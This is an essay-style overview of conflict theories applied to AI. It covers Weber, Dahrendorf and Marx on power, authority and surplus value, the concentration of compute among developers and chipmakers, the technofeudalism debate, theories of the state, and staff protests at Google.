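# Conflict theories and the struggle for power over AI among developers and states

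## What conflict theories claim and who is competing over AI

Conflict theories in sociology and political philosophy explain social order, and changes in it, mainly by struggle between groups with opposed interests. To explain why workers obey a manager, or why poor countries keep selling raw materials to rich ones, a conflict theorist looks first at who would lose under a different arrangement and what they can do to prevent it. The main rival, consensus theory, holds that societies hold together because their members share values and depend on one another's work. Both theories are relevant to artificial intelligence because a few companies and governments control the most capable models and the chips that run them, while almost everyone else has something to gain or lose from what they do.

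### Power, authority and interest

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. Power in this sense exists only within a relationship, so a company may have a great deal of power over its customers and none over the tax office.

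Weber thought the concept of power too broad for most purposes, since almost any personal quality or lucky circumstance can put someone in a position to impose their will. He therefore defined a narrower concept, the probability that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. Power of this narrower kind is authority when it attaches to a position and people accept it as legitimate. An officer's authority over soldiers passes to the next officer in the post, whereas a demagogue's power over a crowd ends when the demagogue leaves.

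Weber's borderline case between power and authority was a big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel. The big bank has power over the others, but it would have authority only if its managers could issue orders and expect the other banks to obey them whatever their content. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the chips used for AI, is in roughly the same position. It can set prices and decide whom to supply first, but it cannot command its customers. A worker, by contrast, comes under the employer's authority even after signing the contract freely. A developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek) therefore has authority over its engineers and at most power over the public.

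An interest is what a group stands to gain or lose from its position. In *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society*, the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf (1959) called an interest manifest when the people concerned know of it and pursue it, and latent when they do not. The idea of latent interests has long been disputed. The German sociologist Theodor Geiger objected that anyone who tells workers what their "true" interest is needs a universal scale of values, which nobody has. Dahrendorf partly agreed and dropped Marx's claim that the true interest of labour lies in socialism. He kept the much narrower claim that people in authority have an interest in keeping the arrangement that gives it to them, and people without authority have an interest in changing it. This helps predict whether a group will support or oppose the existing arrangement, but gives little indication of what it will demand.

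A shared interest does not by itself make people into a group that can act. *Carl Cuneo's Notes and Outline of Ralf Dahendorf, Class and Class Conflict* lists what they also need: leaders, a programme, money, a way to communicate with each other, and a state that lets them organise. Translators who lose work to AI models share a position, but they cannot bargain with anyone until they have most of these.

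### Zero-sum and variable-sum contests

A contest is zero-sum when every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. It is variable-sum when the total can change, so that both sides may gain or both may lose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) regarded completely opposed interests as a special case that would not arise even in war, except in a war of extermination. His everyday example is a successful strike, which does not ruin the employer. The most successful strike may be one that never takes place because the threat was enough. Each side's result depends on what the other chooses, so even bitter opponents are bargaining. John Strachey, a prominent Marxist economist of the 1930s and later a British minister, told Schelling that before reading the book he had known enemies could share some interests, but had thought of those interests as separable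 from the conflict.

Power is a harder case than wealth. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum* (Read, 2011) traces the idea that one party's power must come out of another's from Thucydides to modern international relations. Realists, who hold that states compete for power and security because no authority stands above them, still defend it. The realist Robert Gilpin accepted that two states can grow richer together but insisted that they cannot both gain power, because power is always relative. Suppose two countries each have an economy of 100, and AI lifts one to 200 and the other to 150. Both are richer, but the first country's share of the total has risen from 50 to 57 per cent, and if power follows shares, the second has lost power.

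Whether it has lost anything that matters depends on what power means, and Read finds two meanings in the work of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes described power as the excess of one man's strength over another's, which makes it zero-sum by definition. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons drew a similar distinction. A reference entry on *collective and distributive power* summarises it by saying that A can have power over B, or A and B can cooperate to increase their joint power over a third party. Machiavelli, in Read's account, thought that the Senate and people of Rome could both gain power if they conquered others.

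### Conflict and consensus

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *Division of Labor, Introduction*, identified two sources of social cohesion. People in simple societies hold together because they are alike and share the same beliefs, while people in complex societies hold together because they specialise, which makes them depend on one another and creates obligations well beyond any contract. Durkheim considered class war an abnormal form of the division of labour. He thought it broke out where people had been forced into functions that did not suit them, and that greater justice would cure it. Parsons built a general theory around shared values, in which the stability of any lasting social system depends on people absorbing its common values into their personalities. In the preface to *The Social System*, his main statement of the theory, Parsons concedes that the book treats the organisation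 of political power in a very elementary way.

Conflict theorists think societies are held together by some people coercing others, and they suspect that many shared values are the views of whoever is in power. They need not deny that shared values exist. Dahrendorf used two examples to show what each theory is good for. When large firms began to appoint personnel managers, consensus theorists could explain it well enough, since big organisations needed the post and it suited the values of the time. When a strike by building workers in East Berlin in June 1953 grew into a revolt against the Communist government, consensus theorists could say little more than that the system was under strain. Dahrendorf concluded that sociologists need both theories and should choose between them problem by problem. If he is right, nobody can settle in general whether AI politics is really conflict or cooperation,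 and it is more useful to ask which disputes resemble the East Berlin revolt.

### From Hobbes to Collins

Conflict theory starts with Hobbes, who argued that where goods are scarce and no one can enforce the law, people cannot trust one another and the safest course is to strike first. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), replaced individuals with classes, defined by whether they own the means of production. In the 1880s the Polish-Austrian sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz argued instead that large societies began when one people conquered and enslaved another. Georg Simmel, writing in Berlin in 1908, added that a conflict is also a bond between the parties and helps to hold each side together. Weber argued that people fight over prestige and political organisation as well as property, and asked why the losers so often accept the result as legitimate.

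After the Second World War, Parsons's approach dominated American sociology, and conflict theory revived in large part as a revolt against it. C. Wright Mills wrote in *The Structure of Power in American Society* that the basic problem of power is to find out who makes the decisions that shape people's lives, and who fails to make decisions that could have been made. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that in the United States these were the people at the top of the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch. The book did not start from class struggle, and the sociologist G. William Domhoff recalls that Marxists attacked it as vigorously as liberals and conservatives did. Also in 1956, Lewis Coser developed Simmel's point that conflict can preserve a group as well as break it. Dahrendorf's book followed, and Rex, in *Class without Conflict*, thought that opposing the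 dominant school was perhaps Dahrendorf's greatest merit. In the 1970s, Randall Collins extended conflict theory to face-to-face encounters and the rivalry of states.

These writers never formed a school, and they part company over three questions.

- **What do people fight over?** Cuneo puts the main answers in a line each: ownership of the means of production for Marx, position in the market for Weber, authority for Dahrendorf. Realists would answer security.
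- **Who are the parties?** They may be classes, elites and the public, those who give orders and those who take them, or whole states, and a theorist who picks states will not see much of what goes on inside them.
- **Can anyone regulate the conflict?** Marx expected it to end in revolution. Dahrendorf thought that bargaining, mediation and arbitration could make it much less violent, though they would leave its causes in place. For realists the difficulty is that no arbitrator can enforce a ruling on a great power.

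People use conflict theories both to explain and to condemn, and a person can do one without the other. Dahrendorf kept much of Marx's scientific analysis of the nineteenth-century factory but rejected his role as a prophet, in which he ridiculed the partial gains of trade unions because the revolution was supposed to come first. Someone can believe that the owners of AI companies write the rules for AI and approve of it. Someone else can find it intolerable that a few people should decide outcomes for everyone (power concentration) but believe that this came about by accident, without a struggle.

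Stead and Hobbs distinguish explanation from judgement in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define power much as Weber did, but call its concentration "extreme" only when three conditions hold: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and nobody can contest or reverse the result. Market share figures are evidence about only the first condition.

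### The contenders over AI

Developers control the trained models, so they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. They also largely decide what outsiders learn about them. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, point to OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, hardware, training compute or data behind GPT-4, which made the model harder to oversee. Developers can also threaten to move to a country with weaker rules.

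Developers need compute, the chips and data centres on which they train and run models, and control of it is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These firms depend on one another, since Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, so a large share does not by itself let a firm act as it likes. Google both develops AI and rents computing capacity to other developers.

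Governments make the law and have the police and courts to enforce it. Singh and Reuel list ways they can restrain AI companies, including fines, antitrust suits, compulsory audits and export controls, such as the American limits on sending advanced chips to China. They also suggest that a state could cut a company off from the electricity grid, citing an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' demand worldwide will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. This suggestion fits the United States less well, because private companies own much of the grid there and the government would have to work through regulators. Governments are also customers, and Stead and Hobbs read the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how struggles over power and AI will go.

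Workers and voters own none of this, but they have leverage, the harm a group can do to others by withholding its work, taxes, votes or obedience. Stead and Hobbs name the historical sources of this leverage: employers needed people's labour, sellers needed customers, armies needed recruits, and governments needed people's cooperation. They fear that automation could weaken all of these. Workers and voters are also by far the largest groups on the list and the worst organised, and on Dahrendorf's account, poor organisation keeps an interest latent.

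The five groups overlap, since an engineer at Google is a worker and a voter and may own shares in the company. Their relations are also not purely hostile. Singh and Reuel object to describing states and AI companies as locked in a zero-sum battle. They sort these relationships into four kinds, in which a state strengthens or weakens a company, or a company strengthens or weakens a state. States can strengthen companies with subsidies and protection from antitrust law, and companies can strengthen states with surveillance tools and weapons. The objection is sound, but the scheme leaves out workers and voters as parties, and a government and a developer that strengthen each other may do so at their expense.

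### What would count as a test

The claim that everyone pursues power, which sounds like the common core of conflict theories, is nearly useless as a claim about the world because no conduct could count against it, and so no conduct supports it. A developer that fights a new regulation can be described as defending its power, one that lobbies for the regulation as shutting out smaller rivals, and one that keeps quiet as saving its strength for later.

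Dahrendorf saw the same danger in his own theory. He defined classes as groups with opposed interests in authority, but admitted that inferring classes from the presence of such groups was "a mere tautology", and that finding unequal authority in modern societies was only the start of the analysis. Marx took a bigger risk by predicting that class conflict under capitalism would sharpen until it ended in revolution. People learned something from this prediction even though it failed in the Western countries that Dahrendorf studied. It failed there because unions won concessions and the vote gave workers another way to press their demands.

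A claim about AI must likewise be open to being proved wrong. Its author has to name the parties and their interests before the outcome is known, and then look at cases in which the parties want different things, since power in Weber's sense can be seen only when it meets resistance. A safety law that most voters want and developers oppose can therefore help test who rules, while one that both groups favour cannot. It counts against the theory that owners rule if such laws regularly pass and governments enforce them, and against the view that policy follows shared values if they regularly fail in committee.

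People who don't protest may still be discontented. Mills warned that those in power can manage and manipulate consent, and Weber noted that people submit out of habit, self-interest or helplessness as well as conviction. But if a theorist counts protest as proof of conflict and the absence of protest as proof of successful manipulation, nothing can refute the theory. To use silence as evidence, the theorist has to show separately that somebody kept the issue off the agenda, or that people wanted something else and had no way to get it.

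## Class conflict between owners and workers

Marx defined the two sides of the conflict in advance, by what they own. Owners have the means of production, meaning the buildings, machines and materials that others need to work, while workers own little besides their ability to work and have to sell it to live. He argued that the owners' income comes out of the workers' labour and that competition pushes owners to replace workers with machines, until a few very large firms are left. Marxists who write about AI conclude that whoever owns the chips and data centres will decide what AI is used for, and that governments will mostly help those owners.

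### Surplus value

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx divided an owner's spending into two parts. Constant capital is the money spent on machines, fuel and materials, which pass their own value on to the product as they are used up but add no new value. Variable capital is the money spent on wages, and the work it buys adds more value than it costs. The excess is surplus value. Its ratio to wages is the rate of surplus value, which Marx considered the exact measure of exploitation.

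Suppose a worker adds 160 in value in a day and earns 80. Surplus value is the remaining 80, and its rate is 80/80 = 100 per cent, so the worker spends half the day producing the value of their wages and half working for the owner. If the day's work also uses up machines and materials worth 120, the owner has spent 200 in all, and the profit rate is 80/(120+80) = 40 per cent.

Marx thought that the profit rate made exploitation look milder than it was. In one of his examples, the owner of a cotton mill with 10,000 spindles spends £378 a week on cotton, coal, rent and worn-out machinery and £52 on wages, and sells the yarn for £510. The £80 profit is under 19 per cent of what the owner spent but 154 per cent of the wages. In a ten-hour day, the spinners produce the value of their wages in about four hours and work the other six for the owner. For Marx, wage labour differs from slavery only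 in how the owner extracts these extra hours. The spinners work because they need wages to eat, not because anyone physically forces them.

This arithmetic depends on the labour theory of value, which holds that only labour adds value and that goods ultimately exchange according to the labour needed to make them. Most economists abandoned the theory in the late nineteenth century, because prices also depend on demand, scarcity and how long an investor has to wait for a return. Economists sympathetic to Marx later criticised it too. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, John Roemer (1982) showed that the arithmetic works equally well for any basic input. In a profitable economy, making a unit of electricity takes less than one unit of electricity, even after counting what went into the machines and materials. By Marx's method, then, the owners "exploit" electricity too, which makes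 it hard to maintain that labour is the only source of profit. But owners still receive an income because they own things that other people need, and Roemer rebuilt the theory of exploitation on that basis.

### Why competition forces owners to mechanise

An owner who is happy with a 40 per cent return can't keep producing the same way, because rivals are looking for cheaper methods. Suppose the worker in the example makes 28 units a day, which sell at 10 each. A new machine raises output to 60 units and the cost of machines and materials from 120 to 320, while wages stay at 80.

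| Situation | Sales per worker per day | Outlay | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 28 × 10 = 280 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| One firm buys the new machine | 60 × 10 = 600 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Every firm has bought it and the price has fallen to 8 | 60 × 8 = 480 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| A firm keeps the old method at the new price | 28 × 8 = 224 | 200 | 24 | 12% |

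The first firm to buy the machine gains. The others must then follow, since a return of 20 per cent is better than 12. All of them end up with half their original return, because the worker still produces a surplus of 80 but the owner now has to spend twice as much to get it. No owner has made a mistake, and none could have prevented this alone.

*Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published from Marx's drafts in 1894, generalises this into a law that the rate of profit tends to fall as machinery accumulates. In one of Marx's tables, it drops from 66⅔ to 20 per cent while the rate of surplus value stays the same. Marx added that total profit can grow even as the rate falls. In another example, surplus value rises from two million to three million while the rate of profit halves. He also listed forces that counteract the fall, including harder work, lower wages and cheaper machinery. These forces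 make the law difficult to test, because a Marxist can attribute a long period of healthy profits to them.

A more technical problem is that the example includes an unstated 25 percent raise in real wages, since the worker's wage of 80 bought 8 units at the old price and buys 10 at the new one. The raise matters because, as the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961, a new method that cuts a firm's costs at current prices cannot lower the general rate of profit once all prices have adjusted, unless real wages rise. So competition may well force every firm to buy the machine, as Marx argued, without making owners as a class worse off. His point about competition survives and is the more useful one for AI, since a company may have good reason to automate even when it would prefer that nobody did.

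### The reserve army and the few large firms

As firms mechanise, wages take a smaller share of their spending. Marx gave the example of a capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, that grows to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls to a fifth. The capital triples, but the wage bill rises only from £3,000 to £3,600, so demand for labour grows by just 20 per cent. Marx concluded that capitalism keeps producing more workers than it can employ. He called these surplus workers an industrial reserve army because they are available when business picks up and hold down other workers' wages in the meantime.

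Large firms can usually produce more cheaply than small ones, so competition also drives small firms out of business or into mergers with larger ones. Marx called the combining of existing firms, through mergers or takeovers, centralisation. It is much faster than a firm's growth out of its own profits, and credit speeds it up by putting savings from across society into a few hands. His example was the railways, which joint-stock companies built quickly but no single owner could have built out of profits. In theory, he wrote, centralisation could continue until one company owned everything.

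The revolution Marx expected never came in the industrial West. In 1899 the German socialist Eduard Bernstein was already objecting that the number of people with property was rising, and wages rose too. The revolutions in Marx's name came in Russia and China, where most people were peasants. Marx's forecast of ever larger firms has proved far more accurate than his forecast of how workers would respond. A Marxist who expects AI to impoverish workers therefore has to explain why it should differ from earlier machines, which eventually raised wages. The usual answer is that earlier machines still needed people to run them.

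### When wages fall to zero

An owner can stop paying wages in two ways, which in Marx's arithmetic have opposite effects on profit. If the worker in the example keeps working unpaid, surplus value rises from 80 to 160, and the profit rate on 320 of machines and materials is 160/320, or 50 per cent. If a machine replaces the worker, nobody adds any value, so surplus value and profit are both zero. If machines also build the machines, the machines have no value either, and the profit rate becomes zero divided by zero.

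A single automated firm can still profit in an economy full of workers. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), Morozov quotes a passage from the third volume of *Capital* in which Marx describes a capitalist who has no employees but still draws a profit from unpaid labour done elsewhere. That source of profit disappears if every firm does the same. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx also argued that the less of the day workers need for their own keep, the harder it becomes to increase the surplus. If they need four hours of an eight-hour day and productivity doubles, the owner gains two hours. The next doubling yields one hour, and the one after that half an hour.

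Taken literally, Marx's theory has the odd implication that under full automation, people who owned the machines that made everything would earn no profit in his sense, even though they would be richer than any owners in history. Such a society would arguably no longer be capitalist, since it would have no wages and hardly any customers, but whether the word applies doesn't help predict how people without machines would fare.

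In *Inhuman Power*, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff (2019) argue that a machine with abilities as general as a person's could in principle count as a worker in Marx's sense and create surplus value, in which case capitalism could carry on without people. They also expect AI to become part of the general conditions of production, as electricity and transport are, so that every business has to use it. They disagree both with socialists who dismiss AI as hype and with those who expect it to deliver a life of leisure once workers take it over. They argue that owners have shaped the technology from the start to make themselves independent of labour.

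Roemer's approach avoids the difficulty because it does not measure labour. His test is a thought experiment in which a group leaves society and takes an equal share, per head, of everything that people can own. If the group would then be better off and those left behind worse off, those left behind were exploiting the group. For example, ten people in a society of 100 might own all the robots and keep all 1,000 units of goods the robots make each year. If the other 90 left with nine-tenths of the robots, they would have 900 units instead of none, and the owners would have 100 instead of 1,000. Unequal ownership is enough to make the 90 count as exploited, even though they do no work.

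The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought that this test lumped together two different situations. An exploiter needs the other party's effort and would be worse off if that party disappeared. People whom the owners merely shut out are also oppressed, but the owners would be no poorer if they vanished. Full automation would move most workers from the first situation to the second, which Wright considered more dangerous. Roemer is right that the injustice could outlast work, but calling both situations exploitation hides the fact that owners would no longer need the workers.

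Many workers own shares, but shares would have to be distributed far more widely to change most workers' class position much. The Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances* found that 58 per cent of American families held shares in 2022, directly or through retirement accounts, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the total value. Someone with a $60,000 salary and $50,000 in a pension fund ends up worse off if AI doubles the fund but ends the salary, because the fund's gain comes only once, while the salary is lost every year. Owning shares also gives workers little say in how companies are run. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of the stock, because his founder's shares carry ten votes each. Share ownership does weaken the class theory for engineers at AI companies, some of whom own enough stock to live on.

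### Who owns and finances the compute

The sociologist John Bellamy Foster applies Marx's account of centralisation to AI in *The Fetishism of AI*, an essay published in May 2026 in Monthly Review, the American socialist magazine he edits. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together made $150 billion of capital investments in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 they planned $650 billion for the year. Foster compares the $650 billion with the $180 billion that 21 other large American companies, including ExxonMobil and Walmart, expected to invest.

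The companies no longer pay for all of this out of income. Foster puts the borrowing at $200 billion or more, in corporate bonds, private loans and packages of debt secured on assets, and compares it to the credit that built the railways. An article in New Left Review, a British socialist journal, describes a data centre deal by Meta as typical of a market in which companies are less willing to carry the risk and bankers persuade lenders to take it on. A financial analyst quoted in the article has seen this happen many times, including before the 2008 financial crisis.

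This closely fits Marx's picture of centralisation. The credit system channels savings from all over society into a handful of firms, and the savers have no vote on what those firms build. Smaller companies often end up as partners of the large ones. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more computers and better access to data, customers and skilled staff than rival cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. But lenders also have power over the firms that borrow from them. If the revenue fails to arrive, creditors could take the data centres from some of their current owners.

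Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* of a "general intellect", the knowledge of a whole society built into its machines. AI models learn from text, pictures and code that millions of people produced, and Foster also regards the private ownership of such models as the theft of all past intellectual labour. This argument is more robust than the one about surplus value because it does not depend on the labour theory of value. It does need some account of what a company owes to the people whose work its models learned from, since human writers also learn from others without paying them. Foster's forecast is less convincing. Drawing on the AI scholar Kate Crawford, he expects models to degrade as they train on their own output, but they have kept improving through 2026.

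Marxists also disagree about whether the AI boom will be profitable. The boom's supporters say that AI will raise productivity and restore profits across the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, an article in tripleC, accepts that the technology is impressive but doubts that it can do this under present economic arrangements. If AI does lift profits outside the technology sector for some years, that will count against the Marxist theory of crisis but support the theory of ownership.

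### Rent or profit

Some writers on the left think technology companies have outgrown capitalism. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, calls the new system technofeudalism. An interviewer in New Left Review's *Quantity to Quality* sums up his thesis by saying that "cloud capital" has displaced productive capital, much as productive capital once displaced land. The French economist Cédric Durand also uses the term technofeudalism, but Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, rejects it.

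The dispute is about whether these companies earn rent or profit. Rent is income from controlling access to something that others need and cannot easily produce themselves. For example, the owner of a waterfall can charge a mill for using it without doing any work. Profit, in the Marxist sense, comes from investing in production and selling the result in competition with others. A feudal lord took part of the peasants' harvest by law and the threat of violence, without organising the farming, whereas a capitalist organises production and gets the surplus through a wage contract.

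Morozov doubts that technology firms resemble lazy landlords, because they spend so much. The research budget of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. Morozov argues that Google is an ordinary capitalist firm, though a nasty one, because it uses expensive equipment to produce a commodity, search results. He also worries that blaming feudalism will shift blame away from capitalism.

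Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, replied that feudal lords also spent heavily to outdo one another, on castles and wars. His test is whether the spending makes the whole economy more productive or only widens the area from which a firm can collect. He notes that private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States, after subtracting wear and tear, collapsed in 2008 and had not recovered by 2024, and that productivity growth has declined since the mid-1990s. He argues that if the technology giants were doing what capitalists are supposed to do, the effects should be visible in the rest of the economy.

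The castles are a good answer to Morozov's point about spending, but the economic figures are weaker evidence. Durand concedes that finance, inequality and government policy also affect investment, and his data series ends before most of the AI spending. Foster cites S&P Global economists who attributed 80 per cent of the growth in American private demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related technology. This is hard to reconcile with stagnation, though it doesn't prove that AI makes other firms more productive. Foster's position is closer to that of *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), an article in Capital & Class that treats the boom as a form of monopoly capitalism driven by finance.

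Prices are better evidence than labels of whether AI developers earn ordinary profit or rent. If developers must keep cutting prices because customers can switch to a rival, they are earning ordinary profit, and little of it. Durand reports that Morozov has pointed to such price wars over AI services. If prices stay high while costs fall, and customers stay because their data and software are tied to one supplier, the income is mostly rent. A single company can earn both, as Google may if it has to compete for AI customers while collecting rent from advertisers who have no alternative. The distinction also affects what a government should do, because competition law can reduce rent, but Marx's surplus value would survive in a perfectly competitive market.

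### Whether the state serves the owners

In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels called the government of a modern state a committee for managing the common affairs of the owning class. But in 1852 Marx wrote that Louis Bonaparte had made the French state largely independent of any class, because none was strong enough to rule. Later Marxists accepted that governments usually serve owners but disagreed about how they come to do so.

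In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband argued that ministers, judges and senior officials came from the same families and schools as business leaders and shared their outlook, and that business could outspend everyone else on lobbying. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, replied that this had the causation backwards. He argued that a government in a capitalist society has to keep that society running, whoever its members are. It also needs some independence from individual owners, because each pursues their own advantage and somebody must look after the interests they share. Miliband retorted that if the system decides everything, it should make no difference whether democrats or fascists hold office, and it plainly does. In 1977 the American sociologist Fred Block proposed a simpler mechanism. Politicians need jobs and tax revenue to stay in office,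 and these depend on investment, so they avoid frightening investors even when no one has lobbied them.

Each version finds support in American AI politics. Miliband would have pointed to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who led an advisory board at the Pentagon, and to the executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who kept their company jobs when the US Army commissioned them as officers. Block's mechanism would explain why politicians hesitate to slow a boom that has produced so much of the country's growth. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes how some people saw the technology billionaires at Donald Trump's inauguration as owners who had captured the government, while others saw them as businessmen who had submitted to it.

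Poulantzas's version is the most flexible, which makes it hard to test. It can explain a subsidy to AI companies as serving the owners, and a fine on one company as protecting the owners' shared interests from a reckless member. Testing it requires finding a policy that would hurt owners as a group, such as a heavy tax on computing capacity or public ownership of data centres, and seeing whether governments that want the policy can carry it out. A change of government helps show which explanation is right. If new leaders with no ties to business adopt such a policy and it lasts, Miliband was right to focus on who holds office. If they intend to adopt it but retreat when investment falls, Block's explanation is better.

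China is a harder case for all of them. Durand notes that the Communist Party has kept control of its technology companies, and Foster praises it for making developers register their algorithms with the state. Private owners in China may be very rich, but the Party can change the terms on which they hold their companies. The people who set those terms get their power from their positions in the Party and the state rather than from owning data centres.

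## Conflict over authority and status

A Communist Party official in China can ruin the owner of a technology company without owning any chips. This fits Weber's view that property is only one of several sources of power. Dahrendorf went further and argued that the source of conflict in any organisation is authority, of which ownership is only one basis. If he was right, some of the conflicts that decide how companies build AI take place inside the companies, between executives and the researchers who take their orders.

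### Class, status and party

Weber used "class" differently from Marx. In *Class, Status, Party*, a class consists of people with similar chances in the market, whether those chances come from what they own or from skills they can sell. Marx would put a machine-learning researcher whom several companies want to hire and a contractor who labels images for a few dollars an hour in the same class because both live by selling their work, but Weber would put them in different classes because their chances in the market differ.

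Members of a status group share a degree of social honour and usually a way of life, but they can be rich or poor. Weber's example was the American gentlemen's club, where a boss who played billiards with his clerk in the evening had to treat him as an equal. Such groups dislike people who have only money, and they accept a newly rich man's descendants more readily than the man himself. A party, for Weber, is any group that tries in a planned way to influence what a community does, so parties can form in a social club as well as in a state. The researchers who campaign inside OpenAI for slower development are a party in this sense, and both a millionaire and a junior engineer can belong to it.

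Weber thought the members of a class would act together only if they could see what had caused their situation. He noticed that workers resented the manufacturers and executives they bargained with, but rarely the shareholders and bankers who received much of the money. Likewise, most critics of AI know of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, but few could name a fund that lends for data centres. Weber also thought that status matters most in stable times and class in times of technical upheaval. If so, lawyers and programmers whose work AI models can do should come to care less about professional standing and more about pay and ownership.

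### Social closure

Groups often protect an advantage by keeping other people out, which sociologists call social closure. Weber explained in *Open and Closed Relationships* that members keep a group open when they expect newcomers to strengthen it, and close it when they expect to gain more from a monopoly. Medieval guilds did both at different times. He listed three motives for closure: maintaining quality, scarcity of things to consume, and scarcity of chances to earn. Concern for quality, he added, usually accompanies one of the other two. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both safety and competition. Weber's account gives little reason to treat only one of these as the real motive.

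Weber said little about how outsiders respond. Koch (2003), in *Closure Theory and Citizenship*, describes how the sociologists Frank Parkin and Raymond Murphy addressed this with the concept of usurpation, in which an excluded group tries to take a share of what the insiders hold. The group may ask for admission on the existing terms or try to overturn the arrangement. Koch adds that the two sides can negotiate a compromise, as unionists and nationalists did in Northern Ireland in 1998. Parkin also pointed out that a group can be an outsider in one field and an insider in another. For example, AI researchers who want a say in their company's decisions may still guard their own privileges against the contractors who label its data.

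Theories of racial and male domination fit the idea of closure fairly well. Weber, in *Ethnic Groups*, argued that common descent makes people a group only when they or others perceive it as a shared trait, often through antagonism towards outsiders. The American sociologist Herbert Blumer similarly saw race prejudice as a sense of where one's group stands relative to another, rather than as a matter of individual feelings. Parkin added that before a group was excluded, the state had usually declared it legally inferior, often after a conquest or forced migration. On gender, *Boundary work and social closure* summarises Anne Witz's finding that both women and men tried to turn their occupations into professions, but that men had better access to the resources needed. The idea of closure fits less well where insiders also live off outsiders' work. Koch maintains that men would keep their standard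 of living if the women they exclude disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that women do most of the caring for children and the sick.

### The state's monopoly of force

Insiders usually need their privileges enforced, and in modern societies the state does this. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber gave three reasons people accept such rule as legitimate: long tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader (charisma), and belief in the legality of the rules.

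Rulers also need staff and equipment, and Weber thought it mattered greatly who owned the equipment. A feudal vassal paid for his own weapons and for the local courts, so his lord had to share power with him. A modern official owns neither his office nor his weapons, and Weber compared this to factory workers losing their tools to the factory owner. A government that runs its intelligence work on a model rented from a private developer has partly returned to relying on vassals, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over the terms of such an arrangement. The comparison is limited because developers, unlike vassals, have no soldiers.

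### Those who give orders and those who take them

Dahrendorf divided any organisation in which some people have authority over others, such as a company, a church or a ministry, into those with authority and those without. A person can be on different sides in different organisations, so a cabinet minister may be an ordinary member of a church. The two sides have opposed latent interests, as the first section explained, but each side remains what he called a quasi-group until it organises.

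To organise, people need leaders, money, a programme and the freedom to associate. They also need to have reached their position by some regular route, since people thrown together by chance seldom organise. AI researchers meet this condition easily because many of them come from the same graduate programmes and have worked together before.

Dahrendorf expected conflict to become milder once both sides had organised, because an organised group has someone who can negotiate and sign an agreement. He also distinguished the intensity of a conflict from its violence, which people often confuse. Intensity is how much energy the parties put into the conflict and how much they would lose by defeat. Violence depends on the means they use, from discussion to war. For example, a family's fight over an inheritance can be intense but nonviolent if it is conducted through lawyers, while football fans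 may come to blows when very little is at stake.

The intensity and violence of a conflict have partly different causes. Conflict grows more intense when the same people are at the bottom in every part of life and cannot move up. It grows more violent when the parties have no accepted way of settling it. Their effects also differ. In Cuneo's summary, new people replace those at the top more suddenly when a conflict is more violent, and values and institutions change more radically when it is more intense.

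Two sides can regulate a conflict only if they accept that it is a normal result of their positions, organise themselves and agree on rules. In Cuneo's outline, industrial disputes are really about authority, and wages and working conditions are secondary. That is doubtful for most strikes in the 1950s, but it describes AI researchers rather well, because they already earn a great deal and mostly want a say in what their companies build and release.

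### Staff against management at AI companies

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who attributes such successes to AI workers' shared culture and short supply. But other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. It had also fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after much smaller protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

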